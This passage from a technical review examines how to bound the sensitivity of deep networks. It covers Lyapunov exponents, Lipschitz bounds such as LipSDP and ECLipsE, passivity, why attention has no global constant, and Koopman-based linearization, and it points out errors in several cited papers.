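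The result changes when the network also has to learn. Vock and Meisel trained a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units to recognise the digits by ordinary gradient descent, applying the local rule after each step. Without the rule, the exponent rose steadily during training. Larger corrections kept it closer to 0 but lowered accuracy, which was highest with no correction. The gradient and local-rule updates pointed in slightly opposed directions. Being at the critical point therefore does not by itself make a network accurate, and in this experiment the network moved away from that point as it learned to classify better, which is hard to reconcile with the title of the 2025 paper.

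This result also differs from what Storm and colleagues saw. They trained networks of eight layers and 50 units on the two-dimensional task, starting from weights that were slightly too small, balanced or slightly too large. In all three cases, the exponents were spread around zero after training. They attribute this to the ridges, because a network that stretches near the boundary and contracts elsewhere has exponents of both signs. The experiments differ in task, width and the layer at which the measurement stops, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But they give little support to a general law that training brings networks to criticality.

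Network size may be part of the reason. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) examines LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, in which time runs along the sequence rather than through the layers. Smaller models showed several signs of criticality near the point in training where they performed best. The paper suggests that too many parameters may suppress the effect, similar to how the ridges that Storm and colleagues found faded in wider networks.

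### Changes too large for a derivative

A Jacobian describes the effect of infinitely small input changes, so it may not predict the effect of the finite changes an attacker makes. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) tested this on residual networks trained to recognise 101 kinds of food. It searched for the input change of a given size that moved the output most, then followed the resulting difference through the layers. In an 18-layer network the difference grew about 747-fold, or 0.368 per layer on a natural logarithmic scale. The ratio of output change to input change stayed fairly stable as the size of the input change varied over three orders of magnitude, so for these networks and sizes, the growth of tiny changes was a reasonable guide to the growth of larger ones.

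Much of the factor of 747 comes from how Kent measures distance, as the root mean square over all components. This shrinks distances between images more than distances between lists of 101 scores, because an image has many more components. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, the growth in ordinary distance would be a factor of about 19. However, the search used only five gradient steps, so a more thorough attacker might find larger growth.

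Rates per layer can mislead when networks differ in depth, as Kent's comparison shows. The average ratio was 781 for the 18-layer network and 847 for a 152-layer one, so the sensitivity of the whole network hardly changed, but the exponent per layer dropped from 0.37 to 0.044. By contrast, the ratio for plain convolutional networks with random weights rose from below 1 with two layers to around 100 with 32.

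The linear approximation fails where a network's response bends sharply. For example, the score $\tanh(100(x - 0.1))$ changes sign at $x = 0.1$. At $x = 0$ its slope is less than one millionth, so the exponent is strongly negative and the network looks extremely stable. Yet increasing $x$ by 0.2 takes the score from about −1 to about 1. The usual linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, the size of the score divided by its slope, is more than a million here, but the true distance is 0.1.

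Panahi and colleagues use the same estimate to measure robustness, and in their two-class model its value depends on the loss. The estimate equals the true distance $r$ with cross-entropy, but $\sinh(\alpha r)/\alpha$ with squared error. When $\alpha r = 5$, the squared-error estimate is about 15 times too large, even though both classifiers have the same boundary.

Dynamical systems can be stable to infinitesimal disturbances yet remain sensitive to larger ones. Clark mentions "stable chaos" in networks of spiking neurons, where infinitesimal disturbances die out but removing a single spike sends the activity down a different path. The response to infinitesimal disturbances can also overstate the effect of larger ones. The function $\tanh(100x)$ has a slope of 100 at zero, but its output never changes by more than 2.

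An exponent measured at one image therefore guarantees nothing about the images around it. A guarantee for nearby images requires a bound on the stretching throughout the region, such as a Lipschitz constant.

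## Can a guarantee for the whole network be built from its layers?

The simplest guarantee is the product bound from the first section. ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs, so for a multilayer perceptron with these activations, the bound is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. Power iteration finds each norm quickly. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

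The norm product is often much too high, because the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up. In the random networks of the previous section, it overstated the actual stretching by a factor of about $10^{29}$ at 100 layers. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large network. Researchers therefore look for upper bounds well below the norm product that still take an acceptable time to compute.

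Residual layers make the bound even looser. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so the bound for $x + f(x)$ is 1 plus the bound for $f$ and can never fall below 1. Suppose $f(x) = -0.1x$. Each layer shrinks every difference by 10%, but the bound allows growth of 10%. After 50 layers the true factor is 0.005 and the bound is 117. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) extends the two rules, multiplying constants in series and adding them in parallel, to any network whose connections form no loops. It also corrects some constants in the literature. For example, the sigmoid activation has a constant of 1/4, but earlier work had used 1. With three sigmoid layers, the old value makes the norm product 64 times too large.

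A small ReLU network shows how much a bound can improve on the norm product. It applies the cancelling matrices from the previous section, diag(2, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 2), with a ReLU in between. Scaling a number by a positive factor before a ReLU has the same effect as scaling it afterwards, so the matrices still cancel and the network computes ReLU$(x)$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, whereas the norm product is 4.

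### Enclosing the activation function in an inequality

To do better, an analyst needs to use more about the activation function than the fact that it doesn't stretch. Suppose the input of one unit changes by $v$ and its output by $z$. The slope $z/v$ of ReLU, tanh or sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so $z$ lies between 0 and $v$, which means that

$$z^2 - vz \le 0.$$

This is a quadratic constraint. The norm product uses only $|z| \le |v|$, which would also allow $z = -v$.

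Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, combined these constraints into a method called LipSDP. Number the weight matrices from 1 to $\ell$, with no activation after the last, and let $\delta_i$ be the difference between two states after layer $i$. Give each neuron's constraint a weight, called a multiplier, that is zero or positive, and collect the multipliers of layer $i$ in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$. Adding up the weighted constraints gives

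$$\delta_i^\top \Lambda_i \delta_i - (W_i\delta_{i-1})^\top \Lambda_i \delta_i \le 0.$$

Now suppose that, for some multipliers and some number $L$, the expression

$$\|\delta_0\|^2 - \frac{1}{L^2}\|W_\ell \delta_{\ell-1}\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell-1}\left(\delta_i^\top \Lambda_i \delta_i - (W_i\delta_{i-1})^\top \Lambda_i \delta_i\right)$$

is never negative, whatever vectors we insert. For differences that the network can actually produce, the sum is zero or negative. The first two terms together must then be zero or positive, so the output difference $W_\ell\delta_{\ell-1}$ is at most $L$ times as long as the input difference $\delta_0$.

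"Never negative for any vectors" is a condition on a single matrix. For two hidden layers it reads

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -\tfrac12 W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & 0\\ -\tfrac12\Lambda_1W_1 & \Lambda_1 & -\tfrac12W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\ 0 & -\tfrac12\Lambda_2W_2 & \Lambda_2 - \tfrac{1}{L^2}W_3^\top W_3\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where $A \succeq 0$ means that $v^\top A v$ is never negative. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so all the other blocks are zero. Finding the multipliers that allow the smallest $L$ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem whose global optimum standard software can find. The difficulty is size. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, so 50 layers of 100 neurons need more than 5,000 rows.

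Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate, adds terms that compare pairs of neurons.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that LipSDP-Network is invalid, using a counterexample with two hidden neurons. The network computes $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5$, which is close to a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its slope reaches about 0.93, but LipSDP-Network accepts any positive $L$ as a bound on that slope. The mistake was to assume that the quadratic constraint also holds for the difference between two neurons. For example, if the input of one ReLU unit rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of another rises from 0 to 1, the inputs change by 1.5 and 1, but the outputs change by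 0 and 1. The difference between the input changes is 0.5 and the difference between the output changes is −1, which gives a "slope" of −2.

LipSDP-Layer and LipSDP-Neuron have no such terms and remain valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses diagonal multipliers for this reason. The error also invalidates most settings of Chordal-LipSDP, a later, faster version. The 2019 paper's claim that the tightest variant almost matches a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant is therefore unreliable.

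On a 9-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also report computing a bound for a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes. They did this by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, but each split discards the information about direction that the method is meant to keep.

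### Solving the inequality one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split the large matrix condition without losing anything. The idea is to complete the square. For the first hidden layer,

$$\|\delta_0\|^2 - (W_1\delta_0)^\top\Lambda_1\delta_1 + \delta_1^\top\Lambda_1\delta_1 = \left\|\delta_0 - \tfrac12 W_1^\top\Lambda_1\delta_1\right\|^2 + \delta_1^\top M_1\delta_1,$$

with $M_1 = \Lambda_1 - \tfrac14\Lambda_1W_1W_1^\top\Lambda_1$. The square is never negative, so the input difference $\delta_0$ drops out of the problem and only $M_1$ passes to the next layer. Repeating the step gives

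$$M_0 = I, \qquad M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i .$$

The large matrix is positive definite exactly when $M_1, \dots, M_{\ell-2}$ and $M_{\ell-1} - W_\ell^\top W_\ell/L^2$ all are. None of these matrices is larger than a single layer.

One can think of $M_i$ as a ruler for the state after layer $i$, with a different scale in each direction. The recursion ensures that $\delta_i^\top M_i\delta_i \le \|\delta_0\|^2$, so two states are never farther apart on this ruler than their inputs were on an ordinary one. The last step compares the ruler with the output layer, and the bound is

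$$L = \sqrt{\sigma_{\max}\left(W_\ell M_{\ell-1}^{-1}W_\ell^\top\right)},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value.

That leaves the choice of multipliers. ECLipsE takes the layers in order and, at layer $i$, solves a small semidefinite program for the $\Lambda_i$ that permits the largest $c$ with $M_i \succeq c\,W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}$. In words, the ruler should have a fine scale in the directions that the next layer amplifies. The faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, ignores the next layer and uses a single multiplier,

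$$\lambda_i = \frac{2}{\sigma_{\max}\left(W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top\right)},$$

which makes the smallest eigenvalue of $M_i$ as large as possible. It needs no optimization, only one leading singular value per layer.

In the small ReLU network, every matrix is diagonal, so the calculation fits in a table. With multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for the two neurons, $M_1$ has diagonal entries $\lambda - \lambda^2$ and $\mu - \mu^2/16$, and $L^2$ is the larger of $0.25/(\lambda-\lambda^2)$ and $4/(\mu-\mu^2/16)$.

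| Method | Multipliers | Diagonal of $M_1$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | none | none | 4 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.484 | 2.87 |
| Best single multiplier | 0.941 and 0.941 | 0.055 and 0.886 | 2.13 |
| One multiplier per neuron | 0.5 and 8 | 0.25 and 4 | 1 |

ECLipsE-Fast picks a multiplier of 0.5, which suits the first neuron, whose input the first layer doubles, but is a poor choice for the second, which the output layer amplifies. A multiplier of 16/17 balances the two, and separate multipliers give the true constant. ECLipsE finds the last row here because it takes the next layer into account, and a network with one hidden layer has no layers beyond that.

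ECLipsE-Fast can improve on the norm product by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$ per hidden layer, because its ruler $M_i$ never exceeds $\lambda_i I$ and the norm product amounts to using the ruler $\frac{\lambda_i}{2} I$. In the example, its bound cannot be lower than $4/\sqrt2 = 2.83$, and it comes close to that value. For a network built from the 100 random matrices mentioned above, the bound could not be lower than about $10^{15}$, although the product of those matrices stretches vectors by a factor of at most 16.5.

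Syed and Hu showed that ECLipsE-Fast's choice is not optimal in general and proposed several alternatives that need no optimizer either. One multiplies $\lambda_i$ by a constant $c$ between 0 and 2. In the small network, $c = 1.88$ gives the 2.13 in the table. Another, ECLipsE-GC, replaces the singular value with the sum of absolute values in each row of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$, so every neuron gets its own multiplier. With $c = 1$ it produces 0.5 and 8, which give the exact answer. Nobody can tell in advance which alternative will work best on a given network, but each one gives a valid upper bound, so Syed and Hu recommend computing them all and keeping the lowest.

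### What the bounds and run times look like

Xu and Sivaranjani tested their methods on a laptop, using ReLU networks with random weights, four inputs and one output. The table shows results for two of the networks, with a time limit of 15 minutes.

| Method | 50 layers of 20 neurons | Time | 100 layers of 100 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 49.7 | – | 95.3 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 30.9 | 0.006 s | 74.6 | 0.19 s |
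| LipSDP-Layer | 30.8 | 24 s | no result | – |
| ECLipsE | 19.0 | 17 s | 57.7 | 189 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 18.9 | 83 s | no result | – |

ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers, so it can miss the best combination, as Xu and Sivaranjani acknowledge. Wherever LipSDP-Neuron finished, though, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher. Fixing one multiplier per layer loosens the bound far more, from 19 to 31. On the larger network, Syed and Hu's row-sum variant lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound from 74.6 to 67.6, still well above ECLipsE's 57.7.

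For a network with $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, the computation needed grows like $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. Splitting by layer therefore avoids the steep growth with depth, but not with width. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE failed to finish within half an hour once the layers had 300 neurons, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds for layers of 1,000.

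In the paper's tables, LipDiff, a method that ran on two graphics processors, returned bounds of up to 2.6 million times the norm product, so a scalable method can do worse than this trivial bound. A scaling error in the code seems to explain why CPLip, an older method, has the tightest bounds. Its bounds are almost exactly half those of LipSDP-Layer on every network where it finished, and Fazlyab and colleagues had found it looser than LipSDP-Neuron.

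The methods differed little on networks trained to recognise MNIST digits, with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds between 18.8 and 19.9, and Syed and Hu's best alternatives reduced these by 3% to 8%. Under Fazlyab and colleagues' rule, a margin of $m$ certifies a radius of $m/(\sqrt2 L)$, where $L$ is the bound. A margin of 10 in the smallest network would therefore certify a radius of 0.38 with the ECLipsE-Fast bound and 0.41 with Syed and Hu's.

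### Working backward from the output

Pauli and colleagues derive an equivalent chain of conditions using dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by starting from the last. Each pair of states at layer $k$ has a value, defined as the squared distance between the outputs they eventually produce. At the output, this is the squared distance between the two states, and at any earlier layer it equals the value of the pair that the next layer produces from them. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which the value of every pair of inputs is at most $L^2$ times their squared distance.

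The exact value functions are too complicated to compute, so Pauli and colleagues replace them with quadratic ones, $\delta_k^\top X_k\delta_k$, and require that no layer increase them:

$$L^2\|\delta_0\|^2 \ge \delta_1^\top X_1\delta_1 \ge \dots \ge \delta_{\ell-1}^\top X_{\ell-1}\delta_{\ell-1} \ge \|\delta_\ell\|^2 .$$

Each inequality becomes a matrix condition on one layer. For a linear layer, the condition is $X_{k-1} - W_k^\top X_kW_k \succeq 0$. For an activation layer, it also includes the multipliers. The quadratic form behaves like a Lyapunov function, except that it measures the distance between two trajectories instead of the distance to an equilibrium. In the small ReLU network, $X_1 = \mathrm{diag}(0.25, 4)$ proves the bound of 1 and is the same matrix as ECLipsE's $M_1$. Choosing $X_k$ also deals with the problem of units from the first section, because rescaling the neurons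 of a hidden layer changes the matrix that proves the bound but not the bound itself.

A theorem in the paper shows that, for fully connected networks, these separate conditions give exactly the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron's single large condition. Here a solver finds all the $X_k$ and multipliers together, whereas ECLipsE chooses its multipliers in sequence, which makes its bound slightly looser.

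The analyst can also put several layers into one block. The choice of blocks affects the computing time but not the bound. Smaller blocks give smaller matrix conditions, but each boundary between blocks adds another unknown matrix $X_k$. For a 32-layer network, the fastest division was eight blocks of four layers when each layer had 32 neurons, and four blocks of eight layers when each had 64. In networks of up to eight layers, LipSDP's single condition was faster than one condition per layer.

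Convolutional layers need special treatment, because writing a convolution as an ordinary weight matrix produces something enormous. A 14-by-14 image with 16 channels has 3,136 activations, so a layer that preserves this size would need a matrix of nearly ten million entries, most of them zero or repeated. Pauli and colleagues instead treat the convolution as a small dynamical system that runs across the image. In one dimension, a kernel of length three computes

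$$y[i] = K_0u[i] + K_1u[i-1] + K_2u[i-2].$$

A system that stores the last two inputs can compute this one position at a time. For an image, the system needs two memories, one carried along each axis. Control engineers call this a Roesser model. The condition is then that, at every pixel, the size of the input difference plus the energy stored in the memories must be at least the size of the output difference plus the energy passed on. When this inequality is summed over all pixels, the stored energy cancels, leaving the required inequality for the layer.

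The size of this condition depends on the kernel and the number of channels, but not on the size of the image. For a 3-by-3 kernel with 16 channels in and out, it has 80 rows instead of 3,136. However, the bound is looser because the method uses the same $X_k$ at every pixel and treats the image as if it had no edge.

The results vary widely between architectures. The best came from an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers and 96% accuracy on MNIST. A search for the largest stretching found 13.32, and the method proved an upper bound of 13.64 in 229 seconds, so the true constant lies between the two. The norm product was 25.97. When Pauli and colleagues instead bounded each residual layer separately and multiplied the results, they got 24.37 in 4 seconds. Nearly all the improvement over the norm product therefore came from passing a full matrix between the layers rather than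 reducing each layer to a single number.

For a convolutional residual network of the same depth, the bound was 101 and the largest stretching found was 15. A network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, trained on CIFAR-10, was too big for the full method on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Splitting it into blocks took more than seven hours and gave a bound of 1,273, which is so loose that it certifies almost no robustness. The largest stretching found was 31. The true constant can lie anywhere between these two figures, so some of the gap may be due to a weak search.

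How much the matrix methods improve on the norm product also depends on the weights. In Xu and Sivaranjani's random network with 100 layers of 80 neurons, ECLipsE's bound was still 56% of the norm product. Pauli and colleagues also used random weights, in layers of 32 neurons, but their bounds were close to zero relative to the norm product beyond eight layers. The difference is probably due to how closely the layers' leading directions align. Independent weights with mean zero rarely align from layer to layer, so a reduction of only 44% over 100 layers suggests that the leading directions in Xu and Sivaranjani's network nearly coincided. Percentages from random networks are therefore a poor guide to the improvement in a trained one.

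### Passivity and gain

Control engineers have another way of combining components, which also uses the direction of a response. The gain of a component limits how large its output change can be relative to its input change. Multiplying gains just reproduces the norm product. Passivity adds a condition on the angle between the two changes. If $u$ is the input change and $y$ the output change, the condition is

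$$u^\top y \ge p\,\|y\|^2 + q\,\|u\|^2 .$$

The term comes from electrical circuits, where a passive component cannot release more energy than it has received. If $p$ is positive and $q$ is not negative, the gain is at most $1/p$, because $u^\top y$ cannot exceed $\|u\|\,\|y\|$. The quadratic constraint on a ReLU is a passivity condition with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, $p$ is 0.91 and $q$ is 0.09.

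A chain of passive components is not always passive. For example, rotating a vector $u$ by 60 degrees gives an output $y$ with $u^\top y > 0$, but rotating it twice turns it by 120 degrees and makes the product negative. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) therefore gives conditions on neighbouring layers, such as $p_i + q_{i+1} > 1$, that make the whole network passive. Under these conditions, one layer can make up for a shortfall in its neighbour. The chosen values of $p_i$ and $q_i$ set a cap on each layer's spectral norm, $1/p_i^2 + 2|q_i|/p_i$, which is enforced during training. The first and last layers matter most in this scheme, so the middle layers can vary more freely.

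The step from passivity to a norm cap fails because the cap limits the size of a layer's output relative to its input, but not the angle between them. For example, a layer with $W = -I$ has spectral norm 1 and satisfies the cap for the values used in the paper, but its output always moves opposite to its input, so it cannot be passive with positive $p$ and $q$. The product $u^\top y$ also requires the input and output to have the same number of components, so it is not defined for a network that turns 784 pixels into ten scores.

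The reported numbers do not support the guarantee either. For a three-layer MNIST network with $p = 0.89$ and $q = 0.28$, an attack of size $\epsilon = 0.1$ changed the output by 0.244 on average, and the paper lists a bound of 0.435. But the paper's formula, $\epsilon\sqrt{1/p^2 + 2q/p}$, gives 0.138. The listed figure comes from putting $\epsilon$ inside the square root. With the correct formula, all nine averages in the table exceed their bounds.

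The training did have an effect, since the same attack changed the output of an ordinary network by 1.233, about five times as much. On ImageNet, a standard 50-layer residual network trained with the caps was 61% accurate under a simple one-step attack of that size, compared with 57% when trained without them. These results were measured under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could give worse results.

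### When the inequality is too generous

A bound that relies only on the quadratic constraint holds for every activation function that satisfies the constraint. One of these is the identity, whose slope is always 1. So neither LipSDP nor ECLipsE can return a bound below the spectral norm of the matrix product $W_\ell\cdots W_1$.

That can be too high for a ReLU network. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x,$$

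which has two hidden neurons and a Lipschitz constant of 1. With the identity in place of the ReLU, the same weights give $x - (-x) = 2x$. The norm product is also 2, so LipSDP, ECLipsE and the method of Pauli and colleagues must all return 2. No choice of multipliers helps, because the constraints treat the neurons separately and so allow both to be active at once, which never happens in the real network. Fazlyab and colleagues call the norm of the matrix product a lower bound on the true constant, but this example shows that it is only a lower bound on what their method can prove.

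A local bound can recover the lost information. If $x$ stays between 1 and 5, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the slope is exactly 1. Bound propagation automates this reasoning. It takes a range of inputs, computes the range each neuron can reach, layer by layer, and fixes the slope of every neuron that cannot switch. If the input range is instead −1 to 5, both neurons can switch and the bound goes back to 2.

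In a deep network the computed ranges tend to widen at every layer, so more and more neurons remain undecided. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that bound propagation becomes uninformative on large domains, but that on small enough ones an algorithm can compute the local Lipschitz constant to any accuracy in polynomial time. A ReLU network is linear on any region small enough that no neuron switches, so its local constant there is the largest singular value of its Jacobian. Within such a region, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent from the previous section becomes a guarantee.

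But a certificate from a local bound applies only within the region where that bound holds, which may not cover all the changes an attacker is allowed to make. The analyst also has to repeat the calculation for every input, whereas one global constant covers them all. For all but very small networks, the practical choice is often between a loose global bound and a local bound that is tight only very close to the input.

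### Attention has no global bound

The global option is not available for the attention layers of a transformer. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The softmax function produces the weights by turning a list of scores, each a product of two token vectors, into positive numbers that add up to 1.

A case with one number per token shows the problem. Let the tokens be $x$, $t$ and $-t$, and let the score between two tokens be their product. The new value of the first token is

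$$\frac{x\,e^{x^2} + t\,e^{xt} - t\,e^{-xt}}{e^{x^2} + e^{xt} + e^{-xt}},$$

and its slope at $x = 0$ is $(1+2t^2)/3$. That is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. When the other tokens are far apart, a tiny change in $x$ shifts the average from one toward the other. No finite $L$ covers all values of $t$, so standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The softmax is not to blame. Its constant is only 1/2, as Luo and colleagues confirm. The growth comes from multiplying tokens by one another.

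If the tokens cannot exceed a certain size, the constant is finite again, though in this example it grows with the square of that size. Transformers do limit the size, because a normalisation layer usually rescales each token before attention. But that layer can have a large constant of its own. It divides by the spread of the token's components, after adding a small number, often $10^{-5}$, to their variance to avoid dividing by zero. When the components are almost equal, it can therefore magnify differences by up to $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}}$, or about 316. In a transformer with 24 blocks and two normalisation layers in each, the product of these constants alone is about $10^{120}$. A global bound has to include this worst case, even though real tokens probably never come close to it.

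None of the layer-by-layer methods above covers attention, not even Pauli and colleagues' method, which handles the most layer types, including convolutions, pooling, residual connections and state-space layers. A useful guarantee for a transformer therefore has to be local, restricted to tokens of realistic size and spread. For text, even a local bound has to cover a fairly large region, because an attacker who replaces a word moves its vector all the way to another word's.

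## Can a layer be replaced by a simpler or smaller system?

Bounds on deep networks are hard to compute mainly because activation functions are nonlinear. For a linear map, a single spectral norm gives the largest stretching at every input. Replacing a layer or block with a linear system, or at least a smaller one, would therefore help. The substitute is useful for studying robustness only if it behaves like the original on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones.

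### An exact rewriting that changes with the input

Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2022), in *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*, put a whole network into a linear-looking form without any approximation. Take a single unit with input $z$ and activation function $\sigma$. Its output is

$$\sigma(z) = r(z)\,z + \sigma(0), \qquad r(z) = \frac{\sigma(z)-\sigma(0)}{z}.$$

Collecting the ratios $r$ of all the units in a diagonal matrix $R$ turns the layer into

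$$\sigma(Wx+b) = RW\,x + \big(Rb + \sigma(0)\big),$$

which is a matrix times the input plus a shift. A chain of such layers has the same form, so the whole network becomes $f(x) = A(x)\,x + b(x)$, where $A(x)$ is the product of the weight matrices with the ratio matrices in between. Drgoňa and colleagues call this a pointwise affine map. The ratios depend on the input, so each $A(x)$ is valid for one input only, and computing it requires running the original network on that input first.

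For a ReLU, the ratio of output to input equals the slope, so $A(x)$ is the Jacobian. For smooth activation functions, the ratio and slope differ. For tanh at $z = 2$, the ratio is 0.48 but the slope is 0.07. The Jacobian then contains further terms because $A(x)$ and $b(x)$ change with $x$.

Drgoňa and colleagues study networks whose output becomes their next input, as in a model of a physical process, so one time step is a pass through the whole network. The affine form and the triangle inequality give

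$$\|x_{t+1}\| \le \|A(x_t)\|\,\|x_t\| + \|b(x_t)\|.$$

If $\|A(x)\| < 1$ throughout a region, the length of the state can grow in one step by at most the size of the shift, $\|b(x_t)\|$. The system is then dissipative, meaning that its stored energy (here the length of the state) never rises by more than the energy supplied (here the size of the shift). Under the stronger condition $\|A(x)\| < 1 - \|b(x)\|/\|x\|$, the length falls, so it is a Lyapunov function for an equilibrium at zero.

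For example, the map $x \mapsto 0.9x + 1$ is dissipative everywhere. At $x = 20$ the stronger condition holds, because 0.9 is less than 0.95, and the state falls to 19. At $x = 5$ the condition fails, and the state rises to 5.5. The state settles at 10, which equals the paper's upper bound on the size of an equilibrium, $\|b\|/(1-\|A\|)$.

Both conditions limit how far a state can be from zero, but robustness depends on the distance between two states. The GELU activation function, common in transformers, illustrates the difference. It multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so the ratio of its output to its input is always between 0 and 1. Drgoňa and colleagues list it among the functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but its slope reaches 1.13 near $z = 1.41$. The layer $x \mapsto \mathrm{GELU}(0.99x + 0.124)$ satisfies the dissipativity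 condition at every state. Yet when we apply it repeatedly, a state that starts at 1.31 climbs toward 12.4, and one that starts at 1.30 falls to about 0.2. Both stay bounded, as the theorem guarantees, but they start 0.01 apart and end up about 12 apart.

The paper also colours maps of the plane by $\|A(x)\|$ and interprets the colours as sensitivity to disturbances. This is correct for ReLU networks, but for smooth networks $\|A(x)\|$ can understate or overstate the sensitivity. For example, the small network $10\tanh(10x) - 13.13\tanh(x)$ has an output of about 0 at $x = 1$, so $A(1)$ is also about 0, but the slope there is −5.5. The map for a four-layer sigmoid network marks a large region as unstable, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4 and the weights were chosen not to stretch anything. The calculation probably didn't subtract $\sigma(0)$ before dividing by $z$, which would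 explain the error because $\sigma(z)/z$ is about 50 at $z = 0.01$.

In process control, engineers often need to limit the size of the state. Drgoňa and colleagues trained models of a stirred chemical reactor and of two connected water tanks. They found values of $\|A(x)\|$ above 1 for the reactor, whose reaction can run away without cooling, but none for the tanks. A size limit is somewhat useful in classifiers too, because attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only for tokens of limited size.

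To build dissipative networks, the paper recommends keeping the norm of every weight matrix below 1. With ReLU or tanh, this makes the network a contraction, because the product of the norms is then also below 1. One of the suggested constructions controls the norm by setting the singular values of the weights. The constructions based on Gershgorin discs and the Perron–Frobenius theorem restrict the eigenvalues instead, which does not guarantee a norm below 1.

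### Lifting the state until it evolves linearly

Koopman theory, which dates from 1931, looks for a single matrix that serves every input, at the price of more coordinates. Instead of following the state itself, one follows functions of the state, called observables. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns an observable $g$ into the value that $g$ will have one step later:

$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

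This operator is linear even when $F$ is not, because the later value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their later values. But it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, so in practice an analyst has to pick a finite list of observables.

A short list of observables is sometimes enough to make a nonlinear system exactly linear. Under the map $(u, v) \mapsto (0.5u,\; 0.8v + u^2)$, the term $u^2$ shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step, so the system is linear in the coordinates $u$, $v$ and $u^2$. The combination $v + 1.82u^2$ shrinks by 20% at every step, although $v$ alone does not shrink by a constant factor. An observable that is only multiplied by a constant at each step is called an eigenfunction, and the constant is its eigenvalue. For the map $u \mapsto u^2$, no finite list of powers is enough, because predicting $u$ requires $u^2$, predicting $u^2$ requires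 $u^4$, and so on.

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates the matrix from data. The analyst records states before and after a layer, puts them in the columns of $X$ and $Y$, and finds the matrix $K = YX^{\dagger}$ that minimises $\|Y - KX\|^2$, where $X^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. Extended DMD first applies a chosen list of functions, called the dictionary, to every state. Suppose the layer is a ReLU and the data are the points −1 and 1. The best linear fit is $x/2$, which is wrong at both points. If the dictionary contains both $x$ and $|x|$, the fit is exact because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$, with the dictionary function $|x|$ supplying the nonlinearity.

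*Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2026, first version 2024) uses dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) to replace layers of trained perceptrons. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.3% on Yin-Yang, a toy problem in which a network assigns points to parts of the yin-yang symbol, and from 97.2% to 95.8% on MNIST. The share of wrong answers therefore rose by about 70% on Yin-Yang and 50% on MNIST.

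These results are for the last hidden layer, the most favourable case. When Aswani and colleagues replaced other layers, accuracy was between 75.8% and 94.8%. Replacing an early layer is probably harder because the later layers can amplify the errors. The method is also more elaborate than swapping one layer for one matrix. It requires inserting ten extra nonlinear layers into the network and using delay coordinates, which stack several successive states into one longer vector.

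*Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation* (Kimura and Ohkubo, 2026) replaces everything after the first hidden layer at once. The aim is networks that run on optical hardware, which performs linear operations efficiently, but nonlinear operations are difficult to implement on it. The MNIST network has five hidden layers of 20 units. The dictionary contains all products of up to two of 20 numbers (231 functions) or up to three (1,771 functions).

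They compared two ways of fitting the matrix. Least squares matches the activations of the last hidden layer, while distillation trains the matrix to reproduce the network's output probabilities, with a small weight on the true labels. The distilled model's 20 numbers are the input's coordinates along the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, so the model does not use the hidden layers.

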